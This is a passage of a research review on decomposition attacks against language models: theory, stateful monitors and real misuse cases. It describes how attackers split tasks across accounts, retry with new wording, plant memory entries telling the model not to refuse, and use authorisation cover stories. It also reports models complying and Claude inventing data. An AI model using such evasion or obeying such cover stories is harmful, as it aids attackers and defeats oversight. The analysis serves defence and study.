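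Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this measure on hazardous-knowledge questions that safety filters flagged, allowing up to six exchanges per attack. In the first version of the paper, they reported a mean leakage of 0.95 on biology questions when a small Mistral model split them. The same model achieved 0.43 with PAIR, a jailbreak method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt. Splitting also triggered fewer filter warnings, with 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR.

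To limit leakage, a provider can add a mechanism that alters or withholds the model's answers before they reach the user. The mechanism provides information censorship at level ε if the expected leakage from k questions is at most ε for any questions the attacker chooses and every starting belief in a class that the provider specifies.

When the questions come in separate sessions, the mechanism can't account for earlier answers, so it has to limit each answer separately. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero if, for instance, the answers are independent once the attacker's target is fixed.

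Randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, is one such mechanism. It returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise an uninformative reply, such as an empty message. If the most revealing answer would leak M, the provider sets t to ε/M, capped at 1. An honest user then gets, on average, a fraction t of the usual benefit.

This can make the service much less useful. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 2 units, the provider will tolerate a total leak of 0.5 units over five questions, and the dependence term is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.1 units, so t is 0.05 and the service leaves 95% of questions unanswered. If the attacker can ask 50 questions, t falls to 0.005. Repeats of the same question count towards the 50.

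A more selective mechanism could always answer questions that leak less than ε, and so spare most users. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every mechanism of this kind. The information that an honest user gains from an answer is at most

ε + H + G

H is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if someone already knew what the attacker wants to know. G is the information that makes an attacker more confident of a permissible answer. The bound uses the forbidden question and the starting belief that make H + G smallest.

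A pupil who asks about the history of robot contests may lose little, because a winning design would not reveal that history. But if a physics pupil needs exactly the calibration step that the design depends on, H is close to zero. The mechanism must then withhold most of what the pupil wants to know, unless G is large.

The theory is hard to turn into a working defence because a provider would have to specify the forbidden answers and attackers' possible beliefs, then find the question that reveals the most. That is feasible for a multiple-choice test but not for open conversation. The results are more useful for showing what a provider would have to give up to offer a guarantee.

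### Two worlds with the same requests

Sun and colleagues consider an ideal defender with far more information than a single request. It has the service's whole history of requests, knows which ones the service can link, and has unlimited computing power. It may also know which capability each request would supply. No real defender with the same kind of evidence can do better, because the ideal defender could always ignore its extra knowledge and copy the real one's decisions.

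This defender still can't tell whether separate users will combine their answers. Suppose three apparently unconnected accounts ask the school's chatbot about batteries, motors and sensors. A single cheating pupil could control all three accounts, or they could belong to three pupils doing their homework. The wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases.

The defender has the same evidence in both worlds when the battery question comes in, so it makes the same decision (any random choices also come out the same). The history is therefore still identical when the motor question comes in, and then the sensor question. If the defender answers all three, one pupil can build a contest entry in one world, while in the other three pupils each have one piece of homework.

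Sun and colleagues extend the proof to anything the service computes from the requests, including draft answers, classifier scores, the model's internal activations and updates to its weights. Fine-tuning on the service's own logs therefore does not solve the problem. It may teach a model to recognise what information an answer would provide, but not to identify who will combine the answers.

The proof does not show that the two worlds are equally likely. If three new accounts send their questions within a minute from the same network, the school has good reason to suspect one pupil, and the ideal defender is allowed to use such clues. To calculate how much must be given up for protection, Sun and colleagues need a stronger assumption, called role exchangeability. Given everything the service can observe, the attacker's request must be equally likely to be any of the requests for the same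 capability.

### The cost of stopping a single attempt

Under that assumption, and if the attacker tries each sub-request only once, the lowest attack success rate that any defender can achieve is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the expected number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks during one attack campaign. Each protected task has a necessary sub-request with the fewest matched benign requests. D is the sum of these smallest counts over all the protected tasks, so it is the number of false blocks it takes to stop every task.

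Suppose the contest entry is the school's only protected task, and 400 honest pupils ask the battery question, 150 the motor question and 50 the sensor question. Then D is 50. If the school accepts 10 false blocks, the cheat still succeeds 80% of the time. The school can achieve this by deciding at random, once per campaign, whether to refuse the sensor question to everyone, with a 20% chance of refusing.

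No rule can do better, because the cheat's sensor question is one of 51 that the school can't tell apart. A rule that blocks it with probability r must, on average, also block 50r honest ones, and blocking the motor or battery question instead would block even more honest ones. The earlier example of 10,000 people is the same calculation with D equal to 9,999.

A school with several protected tasks should use the same random choice for all of them. With two tasks and a 50% chance of blocking, a shared choice stops both half the time, while separate choices would stop both only 25% of the time.

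Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests. D was 1,998, so stopping every task would require blocking 17.5% of the benign requests. A defender that could block only 1% of them would leave attack success at about 94%. When tasks share sub-requests, fewer benign requests have to be blocked, because one block can disrupt several tasks. With 80% of the sub-requests shared, the percentage of benign requests blocked fell to 13.4%.

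The number of false blocks falls much further if honest users belong to recognisable groups. Suppose physics classes always ask the sensor question through long-standing class accounts, while the cheat uses a new one. The school can refuse the question the first time a new account asks it and answer the accounts it knows. This way, it falsely blocks each class account only once.

In Sun and colleagues' data, this rule stops every single-attempt attack and blocks 0.8% of the matched benign requests, provided that the people who want each capability share one lasting group. If every honest user is new to the provider, the share of benign requests blocked goes back to 17.5%. For random groupings between these extremes, with false blocks limited to 1%, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of rates fell between 36% and 91%. The model's input doesn't include the account's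 age unless the provider adds it, so training on the question alone can't produce this protection.

### What retries do

An attacker can also reword a question after a refusal, or ask it from a new account. Suppose a task needs n sub-requests, each attempt at one gets through with probability r, and the attacker makes up to R attempts at each. If the attempts are independent, all R attempts at one sub-request fail with probability (1 − r)^R. The attacker therefore gets every answer with probability

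(1 − (1 − r)^R)^n

Sun and colleagues give a formula in which r may differ between sub-requests, and this is its simplest case. The table shows the attacker's chance of success when n is 4.

| Chance that one attempt gets through | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 32% | 88% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 60% |

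A model that refuses half the time seems to protect well against one attempt, but it gives almost no protection against ten. Refusing 90% of the time delays the attacker longer. The attacker's success rate stays at zero over any number of attempts only if the model always refuses at least one necessary sub-request, even when honest users make it.

Real attempts may not be independent. If a chatbot always gives the same reply to the same wording, repeating the question doesn't help, and r is how often a new wording or account gets through. If every rewording fails for the same reason, the attacker makes slower progress than the table shows.

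Honest users can retry too, so the burden of protection depends on what the provider counts. If it counts refused requests, stopping one persistent person takes R refusals instead of one, so a provider that limits the share of requests it refuses can provide less protection. In the favourable case with lasting groups and a 1% limit, attack success rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

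The result is different if the provider counts honest users who never get an answer. The lowest attack success rate is then max(0, 1 − f/d), where f is the share of honest users who never get an answer and d is the share the provider would have to turn away to stop every task. This rate doesn't depend on R, so retries defeat a defence that has to ration its refusals, but not one that consistently refuses the same necessary question.

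The attacker also learns more from each decision than the defender does. After a refusal, the attacker knows to try another wording or account, but the defender doesn't learn whether the refused user was an attacker. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, attackers who stuck to one approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. The median rose to 99.4% when attackers used a standard trial-and-error algorithm whose only feedback was whether each request got through.

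### When no ordinary user needs the answer

These limits apply only if ordinary users also ask for every necessary capability. If no ordinary user wants the answer to one of the sub-requests, that sub-request adds nothing to D, and the provider can always refuse it without falsely blocking an ordinary user. Every training label for it can then be "refuse", which removes the conflict in the loss. Refusal training can work well here, even in a new session and against retries, unless the attacker can find another route to the same capability. Such a task would not meet Sun and colleagues' strict definition of a decomposition, which requires every piece to be acceptable alone.

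More often, a few ordinary users do ask. Let q be the share of askers who are attackers, h the harm that an answer adds when an attacker gets it, and v its value to an honest user. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone when

qh > (1 − q)v

If one asker in 10,000 is an attacker, refusing everyone is justified only if the harm from answering an attacker is more than 9,999 times the benefit from answering anyone else. If one in 20 is an attacker, the harm must be more than 19 times the benefit. This is an argument for refusing rare, very dangerous sub-requests even when they look acceptable, while answering common ones.

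*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate some of these quantities. Experts rate how much a request contributes to an attack, how harmful that attack could be, how much technical skill the answer would show, how useful it is for defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. They ignore the user's stated purpose because three leading models refused a request but carried out the same actions when it came with a different introduction.

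The framework judges one request at a time. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can split a task into parts that each seem to contribute little. For decomposed requests, its ratings for harm and for how often legitimate users ask may therefore be more useful than its rating for contribution.

A model can also answer in general terms and leave out a dangerous detail. The two-worlds argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns who combines the answers, not what they contain. This is most promising when attackers need more precision than ordinary users do. If the physics pupil only needs to know why sensors require calibration, the school can leave out the exact procedure with little loss to the pupil, but if the pupil needs the procedure too, leaving it out is another false block. The GPT-5.2 results also suggested that incomplete answers may still be useful to an attacker's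 helper.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, notes that harmful knowledge might break down into concepts that harmless work also requires. In that case, training a model to refuse requests for any of those concepts would hinder harmless work, so the provider needs evidence about the user.

### When new identities are expensive

Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can keep using accounts that the provider can't link. If each account requires a verified identity, the provider can link requests and limit retries. Wybitul proposes that providers refuse sensitive questions by default but answer them for users with the right credentials. An identity check would be enough for moderate risks, while the most dangerous subjects would require something like a biosafety certificate.

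Adding the user's verified status to the input could also resolve the conflict between training labels. A developer could then train the model to answer a question from a certified biologist and refuse the same question from an unverified account. The provider has to add the status, because anyone can claim to be a biologist in a message.

According to Wybitul, existing services can check an identity for less than two dollars. At that price, four accounts would cost an attacker less than eight dollars, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the risk of being traced. Verification also can't show whether several certified users will share their answers. Wybitul presents the scheme as a high-level proposal and reports no test of it. The scheme reduces privacy, and it could exclude researchers in countries without suitable certificates.

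Wybitul estimates that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries, but a biologist who works on pathogens might need permission for most of their questions. Sun and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own figures. If a provider averages false blocks over all its users, the rate can look low even though the defence blocks many of the people who need the capability.

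### When the attacker can manage alone

A refusal protects no one if the attacker can get the answer from their own model, a search engine or another company's chatbot. In the decision rule, h is then close to zero, and refusing only produces false blocks. Brown and colleagues attribute the gains from splitting in their experiments to the stronger model's answers, so a defence should concentrate on questions that the weaker model can't answer.

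Linder and colleagues include technical skill in their framework partly because a simple answer may add little to what an internet search already provides. Developers would need to reassess how much an answer adds as freely available models improve. Otherwise, they may keep training a model to refuse a question long after attackers have stopped needing the model's answer.

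## Experiments with monitors that look across sessions

When an attacker spreads a task over several sessions, a stateful monitor can find earlier requests that may belong with the new one and judge them as a group, which a trained model can't do. When the sensor question comes in on Thursday, the school's monitor would have to find Monday's battery question and Tuesday's motor question among thousands of others, then decide whether the three are parts of one contest entry. The questions are difficult to find because they share almost no words. Even if the monitor finds them, judging them is difficult because three honest pupils could have asked them.

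### Clustering transcripts across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor to detect tasks that an attacker spreads over many accounts. They first built an attack in which only a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, sees the whole hacking task. It gives pieces of the task to GPT-5.2 agents with empty histories and describes each piece as ordinary engineering work. On ten hard CyBench puzzles, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 36.7% with the agents' help. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught nearly all attacks that kept the pieces in a single conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

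Their monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average of each existing cluster of transcripts, whichever accounts they came from. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
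4. If the request is fairly suspicious, or if several transcripts in its cluster have scores that add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and allows or refuses the request.

Comparing a request with cluster averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored transcript, and few requests reach the fourth step. About 99% of traffic therefore had almost no extra delay.

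To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless transcripts of coding and web-browsing agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
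| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering caught attacks about 30% earlier. But a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and attacks probably make up far less than 1% of conversations on a real service.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could spread an attack across neighbouring clusters and delay the joint reading. Ambiguous transcripts also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The final version compares each request with several related clusters and removes duplicates. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to break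 it reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

The design still depends on some of the pieces looking suspicious. If the battery, motor and sensor questions each score close to zero, their sum never reaches the limit and no model reads them together.

### Keeping an inventory for each account

The detector in *Magnet* can raise a flag even when no single session looks suspicious. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads only the assistant's replies in each session and marks which of these capabilities they supplied. The system combines the marks from all of a user's sessions and raises a flag when the user has collected a preset share of the capabilities on any one list.

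Suppose the list for a contest entry is battery choice, motor choice and sensor calibration. A pupil asks about one item in each of three sessions, which are recorded as 100, 010 and 001 and combine to 111. Repeating the battery question or having a hundred conversations about history wouldn't change that result. The detector also doesn't use the pupil's stated reason for asking.

Isak and Dressman compared this design with two others on 336 test cases. The harmless cases came from real chats and failed attacks. A detector that checked each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages and checked them together found 72.0%, and *Magnet*'s inventory found 75.0%. If half of the cases were attacks, the last two differ by about five attacks, which could easily be due to chance.

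The inventory has a clearer advantage when an attacker floods the history with copies of one message. With 25 copies, the inventory found 66% of the attacks and the 20-message detector found 43%. With 15 copies, however, the detector found 71% and the inventory found 62%.

The inventory's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with the share of attacks found, was 84.0%. This implies a precision of about 95% and, on an evenly split test set, false alarms on about 3.6% of harmless histories. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, the same detector would flag nearly 500 honest users for each attacker it found.

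The real ratio could be worse for people who use a chatbot for years, because the inventory only grows. A robotics teacher, for example, will eventually ask about batteries, motors and sensors. Randomly chosen chats are a poor test of this problem because few contain any of the listed capabilities. The detector also misses attacks that no expert has listed, and it relies on the attacker staying on one account.

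### Retrieving requests with the same purpose

Liao and colleagues look for related requests without relying on accounts. Their system stores past questions, retrieves the ones closest to the new question, and asks a language model what task they most likely serve together. An ordinary embedding model retrieves questions on the same subject, so it would find other sensor questions but probably not the one about batteries.

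They therefore retrained a small embedding model on tasks split into parts, moving questions from the same task closer together and questions from different tasks further apart. The retrained model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, has 22 million weights. On reworded questions from tasks it had not seen in training, it placed 64.9% of the related questions among its first ten results. The best competing model, more than 25 times as large, placed 58.8%.

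Better retrieval also improved the final judgement. With five retrieved questions and Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the system recognised 76.5% of harmful questions as part of a harmful task, compared with 68.4% when the larger competitor did the retrieval. About 91% of the system's harmful verdicts were correct. When the researchers supplied related questions directly, the share of harmful questions recognised rose only to 77.5%, so most of the remaining misses with this judge were probably errors of judgement rather than retrieval.

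Retrieval was much less accurate when the bank contained similar questions from other tasks. Among 50,000 real user questions, IntentAlign-MiniLM's first result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. Adding the parts of 24 other tasks lowered this to 91.0%, and adding five close lookalikes for each question lowered it to 77.2%. With both additions, the first result was right for only 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful questions, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88.0% to 95.7% of harmless ones. A few lookalikes, which a popular chatbot receives all the time, reduced accuracy much more than a large volume of unrelated traffic did.

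*TwinGate* also retrieves by purpose and uses no account data at all. Its training set includes each harmful aim stated in full, which gives the scattered parts a common point to gather around. Harmless requests serve only as examples to keep away from. A new request then goes through two checks:

- An unmodified embedding model looks for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, the new request gets the same decision.
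- Otherwise, the retrained model compares the request with all earlier ones by purpose. One close match is enough to block it.

This system caught at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a related test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker usually had one or two answers by then. The system lowered the success rate of a persistent automated attacker from 99% to 9%. Rewording every request raised this to 16%, and access to the monitor's weights raised it to 18%. Further attempts barely helped, because each failed attempt went into the history and made the next one easier to recognise.

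Memory limits the approach. One graphics processor could hold about 6 million requests, so a service receiving 1,000 a second would fill it in 100 minutes. Merging similar entries let the system keep only a quarter of the traffic with little loss in performance, but performance fell noticeably when it kept 15%.

The harmless requests came from general instruction collections and from harmless tasks that the same models had split, so the test doesn't show what happens when honest users want exactly the same answers as the attacker. The first check may cause a problem in that case. If the cheating pupil copies the sensor question from a homework sheet, the question gets the same decision that an earlier classmate received. If that decision was a block, everyone else who copies the question is blocked too.

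### Ten policies against matched benign requests

Sun and colleagues (Sun is also the first author of *TwinGate*) tested monitors against these users. They reused the 91 programming tasks, which require 365 separate capabilities, and the 11,393 matched benign requests from their calculations. They had confirmed by running the code that each answer to these requests supplied what the attacker needed. To count as usable, a monitor could block at most 1% of the matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests from real chats.

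The experiments compared ten policies, including no defence and one with perfect information about which capability each request supplies. They set the thresholds on separate tasks and kept 21 of the 91 for the main test. Each attacker made one attempt per request.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Within both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier of word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | No |
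| Harm classifier (Granite Guardian) | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Adaptation of TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Judge with descriptions of the protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | No |
| Judge with a list of capabilities supplied so far | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching requests to known capabilities | 93.9% | 1.42% | No |
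| Perfect knowledge of capabilities | 0% | 22.3% | No |

The best working method within the caps left attack success at 97.6%. On 11 other task families not used to build the defences, the same method cut attack success to 2.5%, but only by blocking 64.7% of the matched benign requests.

Some of these methods at first seemed far better at identifying attackers than they were. Every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters, which misled the language-model judges as they had misled a word-based classifier. The judges read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in almost all the matched benign requests that part ended before the actual question. The judge with the running summary separated the attacker's original requests from the benign ones with an AUROC of 0.991, which fell to 0.533 once the researchers deleted the shared opening. The clustering method's AUROC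 fell from 0.998 to 0.502. To keep this clue out of the main results, Sun and colleagues rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so that the opening no longer identified the attacker.

The short reading window also makes the table weaker evidence about the original systems. The judges were versions of a model with only 2 billion weights, and the TwinGate adaptation read less than 5% of a typical request. Repairing the adaptation's input restored some ability to recognise capabilities but still produced no usable threshold. A full-strength version of Brown and colleagues' monitor might do better than its adaptation here.

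The policy with perfect knowledge is stronger evidence because it makes no reading errors, so a better language model can't remove its tradeoff between stopping attacks and allowing benign requests. With one record for all users, the policy stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of the matched benign requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest users, but an attacker who used a new account for every request always succeeded.

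Even the defences that did well on the first attempt failed when the attacker could retry. In a preliminary check that the benchmark could detect a successful defence, the word-pattern classifier limited the average attack success rate to 8.75%, and matching to known capabilities reduced it to zero. After one retry with another version of the blocked request, the rates rose to 98.75% and 98.88%. With five attempts, both reached 100%.

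### Why the studies disagree

The successful monitors and the failed ones faced different tests.

| Study | What connects the requests | Harmless requests in the test | What the attacker tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Similar content and moderate suspicion | Transcripts of coding and web agents | Two months of varied attacks |
| *Magnet* | One user account | Real chats and failed attacks | Padding and repeated messages |
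| Liao and colleagues | Similar purpose | Harmless split tasks and real chats | Rewording |
| *TwinGate* | Similar purpose | General instructions and harmless split tasks | Rewording, repeated attempts and access to weights |
| Sun and colleagues | Content and visible accounts, with new accounts for the attacker | Requests for the same capabilities | Retries with new wording and accounts |

*Magnet* can link an attacker's requests because the attacker always uses the same account, a link that Sun and colleagues withhold. The other successful systems infer links from the content of requests, which works as long as few honest users ask for similar things. If many do, a match between two requests no longer suggests that one person sent both.

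This probably also explains the conflicting results on repeated attempts. *TwinGate* could learn from failures because blocking everything that resembled them affected few honest users. Such broad blocking affected too many honest users in Sun and colleagues' test, where settings of the TwinGate adaptation that stayed within the 1% cap on matched requests blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated traffic.

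The positive results are therefore most relevant to attacks with at least one unusual piece, or to attackers who are careless about accounts and wording. Sun and colleagues' results apply to careful attackers who need only common answers. None of the five studies measured how often real attacks fall into either group.

### When a warning comes early enough

Detecting an attack helps little if the attacker already has every answer. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measure the timing of warnings with a "harm window". It opens when an agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when the agent acts to complete the overall goal. If the school's agent agrees to merge the battery and motor specifications into a contest entry, a useful warning has to come after it agrees and before it submits the entry.

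The test used 1,165 simulated conversations, about half of them harmful, in which a user splits a task into parts for an agent. The monitors were allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. The results below are for three ways of using one model, Gemma 4, as the monitor.

| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The intent behind all messages so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
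| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant passages extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Choosing it beforehand lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

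An early flag can be correct. If the pupil assembles the answers at home, there is no harm window, so the monitor has to act before the last necessary answer, when the only evidence is preparatory questions. Pramod and colleagues studied single conversations, where the monitor already had all the relevant messages. A monitor that must first find those messages in other sessions would presumably have more trouble with timing.

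The experiments also included conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Such monitors would therefore flag some users who received nothing harmful, which matters if a flag can lead to a suspended account.

### Remedies that add information or cost

With perfect linkage, a defender would know who receives every answer. Sun and colleagues calculated that such a defender could stop every attack without blocking any matched benign request, by refusing only the request that completes an attacker's set. They list several practical ways to improve linkage, including reliable identity, payment, rate limits and restricted access, but they don't test them.

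Verifying users' identities would help a provider link requests and limit retries, but it would also attach legal names to questions about illness, debt or a violent partner, and a leak would expose both. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this risk by proving that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who that person is.

Weaker identifiers are easier to collect. *Magnet* suggests linking accounts by payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses, because it is harder to spread requests across these than across user names. But a whole school may use the internet through one address, which creates the same problem as a class that shares one login. A determined cheat could also avoid the school's address by using a phone connection. Shared identifiers should therefore count as weak evidence.

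Rate limits are effective against retries. In the earlier example of a four-part task where each attempt has a 10% chance of success, cutting the attempts per part from 20 to two lowers the attacker's chance of completing the task from 60% to 0.1%. The limit has to apply to a person or to something expensive, because an attacker with free accounts can start again. It should probably count refusals of sensitive requests rather than all messages. Even then, it would most affect people such as cyber-defence teams, whose legitimate requests models often refuse.

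Vetted access, as Wybitul proposes it, affects only people who ask sensitive questions. It suits tasks that require a piece few ordinary people ask for, and it doesn't require a searchable history of all users. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them, so the provider would need a way to approve them and hear appeals. Vetting would be far too burdensome for common questions, such as how to calibrate a sensor.

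All the monitors that search past requests reduce privacy, even when they raise no flags. Liao and colleagues warn that their bank would hold sensitive histories and could combine unrelated questions into an apparently harmful purpose. They present it as a tool for monitoring and triage, which seems the right use for such evidence. A flag that is wrong hundreds of times for each time it is right could justify a closer look or a request for verification, but not a ban or a report to the police. The person affected also needs to know what the monitor combined, because they may be the only one who can explain that the battery question was for a torch.

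Companies could share users' requests to find the pieces of a task that an attacker requested from different providers. This would reveal the most, but it would also expose many innocent people's conversations to companies they never chose to use. Sharing only account identifiers, after a human has confirmed misuse, would expose far fewer people. However, it would often come too late to stop the first attack, and a mistaken accusation could shut someone out of several services. Companies could also share lists of dangerous combinations of capabilities, which would contain no personal data. An inventory such as Magnet's could use these lists immediately, but each company could still compare them only with its own part of the user's history.

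## Records of real misuse and what AI companies say they do

Real attackers split harmful tasks into smaller requests, according to logs recovered from their computers and reports by the companies whose models they used. The same records describe many attackers who didn't need to do this because falsely claiming to have permission was enough to get the model to help.

### Logs from attackers' computers

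Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the user's machine. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, analyses such logs. Hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos lists splitting risky work across sessions and files as an effective way around the models' safeguards, but it doesn't say how many logs it collected or how many contained a split task. Most of the time, it reports, attackers simply claimed they were allowed to do the work and the model complied. Others said they owned the target, were competing in a hacking contest, or were working on a bug bounty, which pays people to report security flaws.

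The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, the toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents. Its operators also wrote 15 playbooks, each for one stage of an attack, and favoured neutral wording. No agent had the whole objective. The operators broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. Talos attributes this to safeguards that judge each request alone. That is plausible, but how much the splitting contributed is unknown, because nobody ran the same operation without splitting it for comparison, and undivided requests elsewhere in the logs also succeeded.

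In another case, an operator with little programming skill asked a model for a tool that floods a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model objected more strongly as the conversation revealed the real purpose, but it had already supplied the basic tool. By then, the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. A test that counts any refusal as a failed attack, as MOCHA's probably did, would have scored this conversation as a successful defence.

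Safeguards could also vary between sessions. In 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking operator, the model refused to run one attack on a live website without written authorisation. In other conversations it accepted short claims of ownership and then tested passwords. This may be partly because new sessions start without the earlier refusals.

Memory features can help the attacker. One fraud operator stored a claim that all targets were approved in advance and an instruction not to refuse on ethical grounds, so every later session began with this cover story. Unlike these entries, OpenAI's safety notes are written by the company's own model.

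A second collection covers a single intruder. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the malware research group OALABS obtained the intruder's working folder, which held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex. Claude flagged policy violations nine times and Codex once, so fewer than 1% of the sessions contained a flag. The intruder got past the objections by claiming to be running an authorised security exercise.

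Both collections come from people careless enough to leave their logs where others could find them. More careful attackers may split their tasks more often, but they may also run models on their own hardware, where no company's safeguards apply.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

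The attackers built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, according to Anthropic, and the agents did not have the broader malicious context. The software tracked the attack's progress and combined results from several sessions. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms running defensive tests, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part.

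Training Claude to combine turns would not have helped if it lacked the context, but better training might have helped if it had the evidence and believed a cover story. The cover story seems to have mattered a great deal, given what Claude did. It extracted password data, created a hidden account for later access and sorted stolen files by their value to an intelligence service. Few ordinary users ask for such things, so many of these tasks would probably fail Sun and colleagues' requirement that every piece pass a filter on its own. Authorised security testers do ask for some of them, which made the cover story useful.

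Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the activity included thousands of requests, with several operations per second. An attacker who needs only five answers would not produce this pattern. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

The number of techniques GTG-1002 used would not have singled it out either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human help. Looking for such software is useful for detecting autonomous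 attacks, but a person who collects answers and combines them by hand doesn't need it.

Outsiders had little way to check Anthropic's account because it included no network addresses, file signatures or other technical indicators that defenders could search for in their own systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission at the time. Anthropic has since published such indicators for many of its 2026 cases. In the original account, Anthropic also qualified its claim about Claude's autonomy, reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results.

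### Split work in other company reports

A case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) comes closer to a strict decomposition. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious code, so the operator used several accounts to ask for building blocks instead. OpenAI describes some of these outputs as not inherently malicious and says the operator likely assembled the code into malicious workflows. It can't confirm the assembly because it can't see what people do outside its service.

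Refusals seem to have changed the operator's requests without ending the project. But OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the group any new capability it could not have gotten from public sources. Although the operator may have saved time, refusing every building block might have prevented little harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four weapons projects whose developers split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. The report covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group in northern Yemen was writing guidance software for rockets and missiles. It had one Claude instance write code, another do research and a third review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all of them.

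The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours was asking Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is especially hard to identify because each price enquiry, tender document and supplier search seems ordinary. This buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls. Someone more careful could have written the briefings without Claude and used the account only for the ordinary requests.

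Some misuse does not involve splitting a harmful request into parts. A company in China advertised more than 20 dating apps as fully human but used Claude to play thousands of invented people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says that the deception and the payment scheme were not visible within any exchange.

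### Accounts that hide people or mix them together

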